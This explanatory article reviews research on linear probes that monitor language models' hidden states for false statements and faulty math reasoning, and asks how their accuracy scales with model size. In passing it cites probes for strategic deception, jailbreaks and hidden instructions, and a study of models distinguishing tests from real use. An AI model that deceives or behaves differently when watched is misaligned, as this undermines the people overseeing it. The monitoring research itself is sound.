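# Do single-layer probes keep detecting errors as language models grow?

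## What a single-layer error probe is and how its scaling is tested

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and some of what it writes is wrong. A probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the model while it reads or writes, and turns them into a score for how likely the text is to be wrong. The probe doesn't change the model. A single-layer probe takes its numbers from just one of the model's many processing stages, called layers, which makes it one of the monitors that need the least computation. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, call probes a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time because they add negligible computation to running the model.

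Much of the early evidence for these probes comes from models with around 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Many models now in use are far larger. Tests of whether the probes still detect errors in larger models can easily give misleading results, because the outcome depends on what counts as an error, which score the researchers report, and what they refit for each model.

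### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a series of layers, and every layer updates it using the lists of earlier tokens as well. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

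Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers. An answer of 100 tokens therefore produces 2,800 hidden states, or about ten million numbers. The simplest single-layer probe, the last-token probe, uses only the hidden state of the final token at one chosen layer. This can work because that state draws on everything before it. Since larger models usually have more layers, researchers often give a layer's position as its relative depth, so layer 14 of 28 is at 50%.

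### Building the probe

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a method for detecting incorrect math solutions. They had each model solve 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and write out its reasoning. They labeled a solution 1 if its final answer differed from the reference answer and 0 if it matched. Then they ran each problem and its solution through the model and saved the hidden state of the last token at every candidate layer.

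The next step is to standardise. Some numbers in a hidden state vary over a much wider range than others, and without a common scale they would distort the fit. So from each number one subtracts its average over the training examples and divides by its standard deviation. On the standardised hidden state *h* one then fits a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

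Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results, and the function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far along that direction a given state lies. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that make this quantity as small as possible:

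$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log q_i + \frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the *N* training examples, and *q* is the probability that the probe gives to an example's true label. If the probe's output is *p*, then *q* is *p* for a wrong solution and 1 − *p* for a right one. The whole quantity grows when the probe gives a high score to a right answer or a low score to a wrong one. The last term penalises large weights, and a smaller *C* makes the penalty stronger. Yuan and colleagues set *C* to 0.1.

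The penalty matters because there are few labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, the recipe fits 3,584 weights to 100 labelled solutions. Without a penalty, a linear classifier with that many weights can nearly always separate 100 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good score on the training examples is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects errors, so it has to be tested on examples it has not seen.

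The same caution applies to the choice of layer. Yuan and colleagues split their 100 problems into five groups, fitted a probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. They kept the layer with the best cross-validated score and refitted the probe there on all 100 problems. The best score among many layers is partly luck, so the final evaluation needs a held-out test set that was not used for any choice.

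Wu and Wei build their last-token probe in much the same way. They try five relative depths between 40% and 100% for most models, combine them with eight penalty strengths, and choose both again in each training run. The token they read is part of the chat formatting that follows the statement under test, at the point where the model would begin its reply.

### Scoring the probe

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong output above a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a probe gives three wrong outputs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right outputs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong output has the higher score in eight of the nine possible wrong-right pairs, all except the pair of 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would get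 1.

Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, here 1/9 or about 0.11. Wu and Wei prefer it for comparing models of different sizes because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so its gains look smaller as it approaches that limit. Steady progress can then look like a plateau. For example, raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 looks like a modest gain on a chart, but it halves the probe error.

AUROC measures only the order of the scores. To work as an alarm, a probe also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags an output. With a threshold of 0.5, the toy probe flags two of the three wrong answers and one of the three right ones, so its false-positive rate is one third. With a threshold of 0.65, it flags the same two wrong answers and no right ones. If every score is halved on a new model, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 8/9, but the probe flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

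In practice, people often choose a false-positive rate first and set the threshold to match. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that setting, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. But even 1% is a lot for a busy service, since a million harmless responses would produce 10,000 false alarms.

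### What counts as a model error

Researchers use the same kind of probe to look for three different things, and a result for one does not establish the same result for the other two.

A probe may look for a false statement in text that the model reads but did not write, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The label comes from a table of facts and is the same for every model, so researchers can give models of all sizes the same test. A low score is harder to interpret, because a small model may never have learned the fact and so may have no knowledge for the probe to find.

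A probe may instead look for mistakes in the model's own answers. Each model gets different questions wrong, so the labels are specific to that model, which makes it harder to compare model sizes. A larger model answers many of the easy questions correctly, so its remaining errors are on harder questions. If its probe scores lower, the hidden states may carry a weaker signal, or the task may have become more difficult.

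The remaining case is an answer that the model represents as false but gives anyway. Identifying such a case requires evidence that the model's hidden states or its other answers indicate the right answer, and it is easy to read too much into that evidence. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the predictions of linear probes on the same models. It used the word "deception", without any claim about intent, for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model's output was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on two of the three question sets. They were more frequent on CREAK, a set of crowdsourced true and false claims, but the probe also made many mistakes there. Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the output was unsure, or because each did better on different questions.

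Liu and colleagues add that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden states. The model may not use it when producing the answer.

### From image models to language models

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks, without disturbing the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, the share of pictures that a probe misclassified fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The deepest layers therefore worked best for their purpose, but their probes predicted the same thing that the network had learned to output. A language model is not trained to output whether a sentence is true.

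Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to detecting false statements. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities and chemical elements, and recorded the hidden states of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, as they processed the sentences. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe, and they always tested it on a topic excluded from its training data. At the best layer, it classified an average of 71% of the sentences correctly for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached only 54% on sentence representations from BERT, an earlier language model, which suggests that the wording alone did not reveal which sentences were true.

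Azaria and Mitchell's results were weaker on text that the model had written itself. They had OPT continue true statements, and three people checked the 245 resulting sentences. The classifier, trained only on the ready-made sentences, ranked these fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76 at the best layer, but classified only 64% correctly. It labeled about 70% of them true, although about half were false. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to reset the threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th of 32, and they could not explain why.

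Later researchers replaced the small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell used in 2023 with linear classifiers. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal* that Levinstein and Herrmann tested the original network, which was trained only on affirmative sentences, and found that it failed on sentences negated with "not".

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) broadened the doubts about transfer. It tested probes only on answers that the models wrote themselves. Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave free-form answers to ten datasets, which ranged from trivia to mathematics and film reviews, and a linear probe then had to tell wrong answers from right ones. The probe's performance depended heavily on which token it read. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe on the last token of a trivia answer reached an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe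 on the tokens that hold the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, reached 0.85. For a Llama 3 model on the same questions, the gain was only from 0.81 to 0.83, so the size of this effect varies a good deal between models.

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal for wrong answers, because their measure also counted a probe as successful if it ranked the answers in reverse. The probes also rarely did better than a method that used only the model's output scores, without access to hidden states. Probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, for example from one set of factual questions to another. The paper concludes that models carry several task-specific signals of truthfulness and that anyone who deploys such a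 detector should be careful. Researchers call a mismatch between training data and later use a distribution shift. It limits every scaling result too, since a trend measured on trivia questions may not hold for other tasks.

The same study's title refers to a more hopeful finding. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. For some groups of questions on which Mistral-7b-instruct showed no preference for the right answer, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. So the hidden states can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones even when the model does not usually answer correctly.

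### Three questions about scaling

Azaria and Mitchell wrote that they intended to try larger models next, and neither they nor Orgad and colleagues compared models of clearly different sizes. Asking whether a probe still works as model size varies involves several questions, which can have different answers.

A fair test of whether the best achievable score rises as models grow needs the same held-out examples for every model, a new probe for each, and so many labels that more would hardly help. With too few labels, the score reflects how quickly the probe learns rather than how much information the hidden states contain. Wu and Wei therefore trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels, scored them on a fixed test set of 36,000 examples per task, and fitted formulas for how probe error changes with model size and label count.

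Testing whether one layer still suffices requires comparing the single-layer probe with a probe that reads more of the same model. Wu and Wei use an all-layer probe named CC++, which also scores every token. On Qwen2.5-7B, it has 100,352 weights, while the last-token probe has 3,584. A single-layer probe could improve with each increase in model size and still fall further behind an all-layer probe. The number of labels also affects the comparison, because the larger probe has more weights to fit.

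An old probe's weights usually cannot be reused on a new model, because if the new model's hidden states are longer, they contain more numbers than the probe has weights. Hidden states of equal length would not help much, since Alain and Bengio remark that neurons may have entirely different roles even in two separately trained copies of one network. Wu and Wei assume that each new model needs a new probe. The other choices in the setup might carry over, namely the relative depth, the token, the strength of the penalty and perhaps the threshold. Recalibration includes choosing any of these again. Azaria and Mitchell's results on two models give some reason to doubt that these choices carry over. Both models have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but of the layers tried, the 20th was best for OPT and the 16th for Llama 2.

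## False factual statements in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and Wei tested whether probes improve as models grow, and one of their tasks was detecting false factual statements. They used 20 base models (pre-trained only) from five families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma-4, Mistral's Ministral-3, and OLMo-3 from the Allen Institute for AI.

In Qwen2.5, the model family with the most sizes, the last-token probe's AUROC rose from about 0.74 at 0.5 billion parameters to about 0.94 at 72 billion. AUROC also rose with size in the other four families, though only slightly in one.

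### The Truth dataset

The statements come from Wikidata5M, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. One entry lists Bruce Darnell's military branch as the United States Army, and a template turns it into "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army." Wu and Wei made the false version by replacing the object with the correct one for another subject with the same relation, here the United States Marine Corps. They wrote one template for each of 37 relations, such as birthplace and record label. Because they used templates for the wording and the database for the labels, they didn't need a language model to write or label the statements.

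A minimal pair is two examples that differ only in the part that determines the label. Such pairs make it harder for a probe to succeed by learning which words appear mostly in false examples instead of learning truth. To see how common this problem is, Wu and Wei trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words and two-word phrases in a text, on public safety datasets. It reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on the 14 datasets where they could score it. On the same 14, an all-layer probe of Qwen2.5-7B reached a median AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labels, which leaves larger models little room to do better. In their new dataset, *Truth*, every false object is the true object of some other subject, so the object alone reveals little about whether a statement is true.

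Most public safety datasets concern harmful or manipulative text. Older datasets of plain facts are limited more by being too easy than by wording that gives away the answers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of the true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark assembled in 2023, and most of these classifiers scored close to chance. One of them, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-English translations, got 49% right. The published probes of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B both got 97% right on that test, so they clearly used more than the wording. But because both scores are near the maximum, the test can't show whether model size helps.

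*Truth* is harder, partly because Wu and Wei put all statements of any one relation in either the training data or the test data. The 36,000 test statements therefore cover relations that are absent from the training data, such as marriages and the original languages of films.

The dataset also has flaws. In two of the test relations, spelling gives clues to the right answer. For example, a person's given name usually resembles the start of the full name. A classifier without access to hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.85 on given names and 0.61 on the relation "is a subclass of". Wu and Wei noticed this but left the test set unchanged. Some labels are also wrong. In one of the three random test pairs printed in the paper, the statement that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson (Katy Perry) is married to Russell Edward Brand is labeled true, though they divorced in 2012. Such labels limit how low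 the measured error can go, however good the model is.

### The size law

With a million training labels, the probe errors of the seven Qwen2.5 models lie close to a straight line when both error and model size are on logarithmic scales. A straight line there means

$$\log E = \log A - \alpha \log N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

*E* is the probe error, and *N* is the number of parameters in billions. *A* is the error that the line gives for a model with 1 billion parameters, and α sets how steeply the error falls as models grow.

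The paper's main text gives *A* = 0.15 and α = 0.22 for the all-layer probe, CC++. The appendices give α = 0.28 for the last-token probe, and its *A* can be estimated from the results on the smallest and largest models. On the smallest model, the all-layer probe had an error of 0.18 and an AUROC 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's, which puts the last-token error at about 0.26. On the largest model, the all-layer error was 0.056 and the AUROC gap was below 0.005. With α = 0.28, an *A* of about 0.2 roughly fits both results.

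Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.82 for the last-token probe and 0.86 for CC++. A tenfold increase in size multiplies it by $10^{-\alpha}$, which is 0.53 and 0.61 respectively. Halving the last-token probe's error therefore requires a model about twelve times as large.

If the line held all the way to a trillion parameters, the last-token error would be

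$$E(1000) \approx 0.2 \times 1000^{-0.28} \approx 0.03,$$

an AUROC of about 0.97. The same sum for CC++ also gives about 0.03. This is only arithmetic, about 14 times beyond the largest model that Wu and Wei tested. In their range they saw no sign of the line flattening out: when they added a constant minimum error to the formula, the best value for it on *Truth* was zero. A minimum must exist somewhere, if only because of the wrong labels.

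Larger models usually have more layers as well as more parameters, but depth alone doesn't explain the improvement. The data include three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both have 28. In each pair, the larger model had a lower last-token error on all six tasks in the study, typically by about 40%.

### The label law

The size law describes probes trained with plenty of labels. With very few, a probe can only guess, and its error is 0.5. As the number of labels *D* increases, the error falls from 0.5 toward *E(N)*. Wu and Wei write the share of the gap 0.5 − *E(N)* that remains after *D* labels as $D_0/(D + D_0)$, where $D_0$ is the number of labels that halves the gap. They tried six curves, and this one fitted best overall among the four with a single constant.

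For the all-layer probe, $D_0$ fell from about 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 240 on the largest, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Writing $D_0 = B/\sqrt{N}$ gives their label law for CC++:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The new constant *B* is the number of labels that takes a 1-billion-parameter model halfway. On Qwen2.5 it is about 3,400.

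The error of the last-token probe falls more gradually, so its version has one more constant, the steepness *g*:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B^{g}}{B^{g} + (D\sqrt{N})^{g}}$$

Setting *g* to 1 gives back the first formula. On Qwen2.5, the last-token probe has *B* = 304 and *g* = 0.61. Because *B* is small, the probe gets halfway with far fewer labels than CC++, but its low *g* slows progress after that. Going from half to nine tenths of the distance requires 9 times as many labels when *g* is 1, but about 37 times as many when it is 0.61.

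For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the size law gives a lowest last-token error of roughly 0.11 when *A* is about 0.2. With 1,000 labels, about a fifth of the gap between chance and this minimum remains, so the formula gives an error of 0.19. With 100,000 labels, it gives 0.12. A probe trained on 1,000 labels may therefore have a much higher error than the hidden states would allow.

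The square root of *N* is less well supported for the last-token probe than for CC++. When Wu and Wei fitted the exponent to the data, they got 0.80 on Qwen2.5 and values from 0.50 to 1.48 across the five families. They kept one half so that both probes would share a formula. On models and label counts outside the fit, the fitted exponent predicted last-token errors no better than one half did.

Both laws also work reasonably well for an alarm with a fixed threshold. Wu and Wei replaced probe error with the share of false statements that the probe misses at a 1% false-positive rate. For the last-token probe, the formula typically differed from the measurement by 0.02 to 0.04, somewhat more than for probe error.

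### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

A formula with free constants can fit seven points well and still predict the eighth badly. Wu and Wei therefore fitted their laws to the three or more smallest models in a family and predicted the result for the next size up. They pooled the results across both probes, all six tasks and the three families with at least four sizes, which gave 72 predictions at the largest number of labels.

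The predicted error was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line of error against the logarithm of model size was within 0.02 in 54% of cases when drawn through the two largest models in the fit, and in 46% when drawn through all the models in the fit.

How much a miss of 0.02 matters depends on the size of the error being predicted. If the true error is 0.06, the miss is a third of it. Neighbouring models also tend to have similar errors, so the size law should be compared with the assumption that the error stays the same from one size to the next. The size law had a median relative miss of 19%, compared with 26% for the no-change assumption, which is a modest advantage over a single step.

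The law does much better over several steps in model size. From the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, which have at most 3 billion parameters, it predicted the errors at 32 and 72 billion parameters to within 0.02 in 68% of 22 cases, compared with 23% for assuming no change. The largest of these jumps, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, is a factor of 24, while the jump from 72 billion to a trillion is a factor of 14. This gives the trillion-parameter figure a little support, although that figure extrapolates beyond the largest model measured.

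All of these predictions are for probes with the most labels. Over the whole range from 32 to a million labels, only 47% of the predictions came within 0.02. The size law has passed a harder test than the label law, and the 72% figure does not cover both.

### Differences between families

As models grow, the probe error on *Truth* changes in the same direction in every family, but at different rates. The table gives the factor by which each doubling of model size multiplies the error.

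| Family | Base models tested | α, last-token probe | Factor per doubling, last-token probe | Factor per doubling, CC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 (0.8B to 9B) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 (E2B to 31B) | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 (7B and 32B) | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 (0.5B to 72B) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 (3B to 14B) | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Tenfold growth in model size cuts the last-token error by about two thirds at the Qwen3.5 rate and by 12% at the Ministral-3 rate. If a 72-billion-parameter model has an error of 0.06, a trillion-parameter model of the same family would have an error of about 0.02 at the first rate and 0.05 at the second. Model size alone is therefore not enough to predict probe error.

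Some of the spread could come from having so few models. Wu and Wei checked this by fitting the law to shorter stretches of the Qwen2.5 range. Fits to two neighbouring sizes gave a last-token α between 0.14 and 0.43, while fits to six gave 0.26 or 0.27. They conclude that the slope settles once the largest model is about ten times the size of the smallest, a range that only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 cover. Still, Ministral-3's slope is lower than that of any Qwen2.5 stretch of similar range, and the slopes of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are higher, so the choice of sizes probably doesn't explain all of the spread. OLMo-3 has only two models, and a line can always fit two points perfectly.

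The slope for the last-token probe is positive over all six two-model stretches, so its error fell at every step from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The error of CC++ rose slightly at one of the six steps.

### Post-trained, mixture-of-experts and partly trained models

The laws come from base models, but the chatbots people monitor are post-trained. In an appendix, Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on *Truth* with the post-trained versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes. With 100,000 labels, the error for each post-trained model was between 0.60 and 0.87 times that for its base model. The slope at that number of labels was about the same, 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the base models.

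However, the formulas from the base models did not fit the post-trained models. They predicted too high an error in all 56 combinations of size and label count, by 0.084 on average. The mismatch was large because the probes of post-trained models learned much faster, with *B* dropping from 281 to 16. One possible reason is that the probe reads a chat-formatting token, and post-trained models have had more training on chat formatting.

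In OLMo-3, post-training lowered the error from 0.111 to 0.096 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.072 to 0.062 at 32 billion. Nearly all of that improvement appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, in which the model imitates example answers. But the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 extrapolated from Qwen3.5 base models of at most 9 billion parameters.

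Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 35 billion. Its last-token error was 0.044. The line for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion, so by this measure the model is equivalent to an ordinary one of about 13 billion. The same calculation puts Gemma-4 26B-A4B at about 15 billion. Two models are too few to determine which parameter count to use in the formula, and the choice matters for a trillion-parameter model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

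The study also included three other mixture-of-experts models, but no ordinary models from the same families. Among these three, family again mattered more than size. Kimi-Linear, with 48 billion parameters in total, had a worse error (0.092) than two Nemotron models from NVIDIA with 30 billion each (0.058 and 0.070).

Probe error also depends on how a model was trained. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 7B at several points during its pre-training. Its last-token error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage, more than 1.4 million steps later, and was 0.111 in the released base model. The 32-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.103 at the end of its own first stage, so the smaller model's later training closed most of the gap between them. Three older Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, had errors of 0.14 to 0.29, higher than every other family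 at similar sizes. The size law holds for models from one family and one generation, and part of the apparent effect of size may come from how well each model was trained.

### The other five tasks

Wu and Wei used the same method to test detection of five more things: sycophancy (here, an assistant agreeing with a user's false claim), harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks (text that pushes a model to comply), harmful instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and violations of a content policy. The last-token error fell as models grew in every task and model family, with α between 0.05 and 1.1.

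The paper's best data for comparing tasks come from CC++ on Qwen2.5. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.75 on harmful requests and sycophancy, by 0.87 to 0.88 on jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and by 0.89 on policy violations. Policy violations also had the poorest fit. Wu and Wei suspect noisy labels, since the labels came partly from human votes and partly from language models. In Gemma-4, a doubling lowered the error on policy violations by only about 3%.

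*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* also reported a power law in model size, but for a different property. It used linear probes to look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Smooth growth with size therefore extends beyond facts and beyond one research team's datasets.

### More knowledge or a clearer signal

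A larger model may represent truth more clearly, or it may have learned more facts. These two possibilities are hard to separate in *Truth* because Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure subjects along with famous ones. For example, a small model has probably never learned who operated the Canadian warship Windflower.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of facts a model can memorise, including facts from Wikidata, grows in proportion to its size. Its models had at most half a billion parameters, so the result doesn't directly cover the model sizes Wu and Wei studied. But it makes it likely that a good part of the improvement comes from larger models knowing more. OLMo-3's steady gains during pre-training also fit this explanation.

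The sycophancy data offer a partial check on whether larger models did better because they knew more. For that task, Wu and Wei kept only facts on which the smallest post-trained Qwen2.5 model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. If that model already knew these facts, more knowledge could not explain the improvement with size, yet the CC++ error fell faster with size than it did on *Truth*. However, the filter is weak, and many pairs may have passed by luck. About 72,000 pairs passed, out of some 576,000 in *Truth*. If the model judged all of them, that is one in eight, while random answers would let one in four through.

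*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used a task that depends less on stored knowledge, probing a middle layer of the Pythia models for associations given in the prompt. Accuracy ended near chance in the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and was between 0.65 and 0.71 at every size from 1 billion upward. The comparison with Wu and Wei is loose because the models and the measure differ, but it suggests that probes need not keep improving with model size when the answer doesn't have to be stored in the model.

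It is also possible that the probe detects something close to truth, but not truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes trained on plain true and false statements may track how coherent or likely a text is. That concern applies to *Truth*, where the false object comes from an unrelated subject and may just be an unlikely continuation. Larger models are better at predicting text, so a probe of likelihood would improve with size too. Comparing the probe's score with the probability the model assigns to each statement would help distinguish truth from likelihood.

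### Statements the model did not write

Every sentence in *Truth* comes from a template, and the assistant's reply in the sycophancy task is a fixed phrase, so none of the false statements is a mistake that the model made. When a model reads a false statement about something it knows, its hidden states can reflect the conflict. But when a model makes a factual mistake of its own, it often doesn't know the answer or has learned a wrong one, so there may be no conflict for a probe to detect. A larger model's greater knowledge will help a probe on *Truth*, but the mistakes the model still makes are concentrated where it lacks knowledge.

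Probes of a model's own answers are also less general. In *Truth*, a probe trained on some relations works on others. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes to detect whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers were correct, and found that they generally failed on tasks other than the one they were trained on. Most pairs of probes had nearly perpendicular directions, so a high score on one did little to predict the score on the other. These probes used the last layer, which may not be the best layer to probe.

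*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar limit in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, and those for five types of true and false statement also worked on each other's data. However, they worked on only some of the earlier honesty benchmarks that use the model's own answers. Probes trained on all the types of data together did well on all of it, so the information was present in the hidden states. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed much the same pattern, so in this comparison a ninefold increase in size did not make probes trained on supplied statements reliable at detecting the model's own falsehoods.

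## Faulty mathematical reasoning in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters

Mathematics lets researchers test probes on a model's own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues fitted their last-token probe to finished solutions by nine models, six of them from the Qwen2.5 family.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped to 0.669 at 7 billion and 0.762 at 14 billion, and was above 0.95 at 32 and 72 billion. But these scores come from only 100 problems per model, and the probe is probably largely detecting how hard a problem is for the model rather than a mistake in the solution.

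### Scores by model size

The table lists the nine models in order of size. "Cross-validated" scores come from the same 100 problems that Yuan and colleagues used to fit the probe and choose its layer.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated (100 problems) | AUROC on 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | none |
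| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | none |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | none |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | none |

The drop in AUROC at 7B and 14B is too large to be due only to chance in which problems were chosen. With 100 problems, the usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives a margin of about ±0.11 for the 7B model and ±0.10 for the 14B model, so both ranges end well below the 3B model's 0.953. The difference between 32B and 72B is small enough to be chance.

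The cross-validated scores are weak evidence of a trend, though. On new problems, the 1.5B model's score fell from 0.918 to 0.724, while the 7B model's rose from 0.669 to 0.737. That puts these two models about level, with the 3B model as the exception. Choosing the best layer on the same 100 problems also raises the cross-validated scores somewhat. The three largest Qwen2.5 models have only cross-validated scores. If the 72B model's score fell as much on new problems as the 1.5B model's did, it would be about 0.78, and little of the recovery at large sizes would remain.

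Another oddity of the 72B model is that it solved 33% of the problems, fewer than the 1.5B model and about half as many as the 14B model. A much larger model from the same family should do better at competition mathematics, so something in the setup may have caused many of its failures. One possible cause is the length limit, which Yuan and colleagues list as 512 new tokens for step-by-step solutions and 1,024 for a "full" setting. The limit can cut off a long solution before the answer, and the solution then counts as wrong. Its last token would come in the middle of a calculation instead of after a final answer, and a linear probe could detect that difference very easily.

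This is an inference, since the paper does not report how many solutions reached the limit. It would explain why the 72B model has both the lowest accuracy and the highest AUROC. It would also fit how few labels the probe needed, since 20 problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.956 on the 3B model. However, Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference in length between right and wrong texts from the 3B model, which is evidence against it. They report this result with their tests on the first step of each solution, so it may not apply to whole solutions.

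Yuan and colleagues explain the dip by what they call a capability–separability trade-off. In their account, middle-sized models make fewer mistakes than small ones, but those mistakes are less systematic, so a linear classifier separates them less well. The largest models, they argue, then represent their mistakes more linearly. The accuracy figures fit the claim that middle-sized models make fewer mistakes, because the two Qwen2.5 models in the dip solved the most problems.

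Their other data give this explanation less support. When they had models attempt 50 problems five times each, the 3B model had both right and wrong attempts on 18 problems, the 7B model on 13 and the 14B model on 18. By this measure the middle-sized models were no more erratic than the small one, although they could still have made more varied kinds of mistakes. A probe can also score well on a model with 7 billion parameters. The probe for the DeepSeek model in the table, a Qwen model of that size with further training on reasoning, reached 0.852 on new problems.

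### How a probe can read difficulty instead of a mistake

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a problem is hard will give a high score to 90% of the wrong solutions and 10% of the right ones. With ties counted as half, its AUROC is 0.90. Yet the probe does not detect mistakes. If the model gets a problem right on one attempt and wrong on another, both attempts receive the same score.

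Language models carry a signal of how difficult a problem is. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted linear probes to 60 models, using 500 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions rated for difficulty by how well human contestants did. The probes read the tokens at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The rank correlation between predicted and rated difficulty was between 0.82 and 0.88, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly.

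This difficulty signal grows slowly with model size. The gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.045}$, where *N* is the number of parameters, so it is about 10% smaller in a model ten times as large. This is a much slower gain than on false facts. The fit is loose, with size accounting for 40% of the variation between models. For grade-school problems, where the difficulty ratings came from other language models' results, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58 and hardly changed with size.

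In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the correlation for competition problems stayed between 0.84 and 0.85 from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and reached 0.88 at 72 billion. It did not dip at 7 or 14 billion, so a weaker representation of human difficulty does not explain the dip that Yuan and colleagues found.

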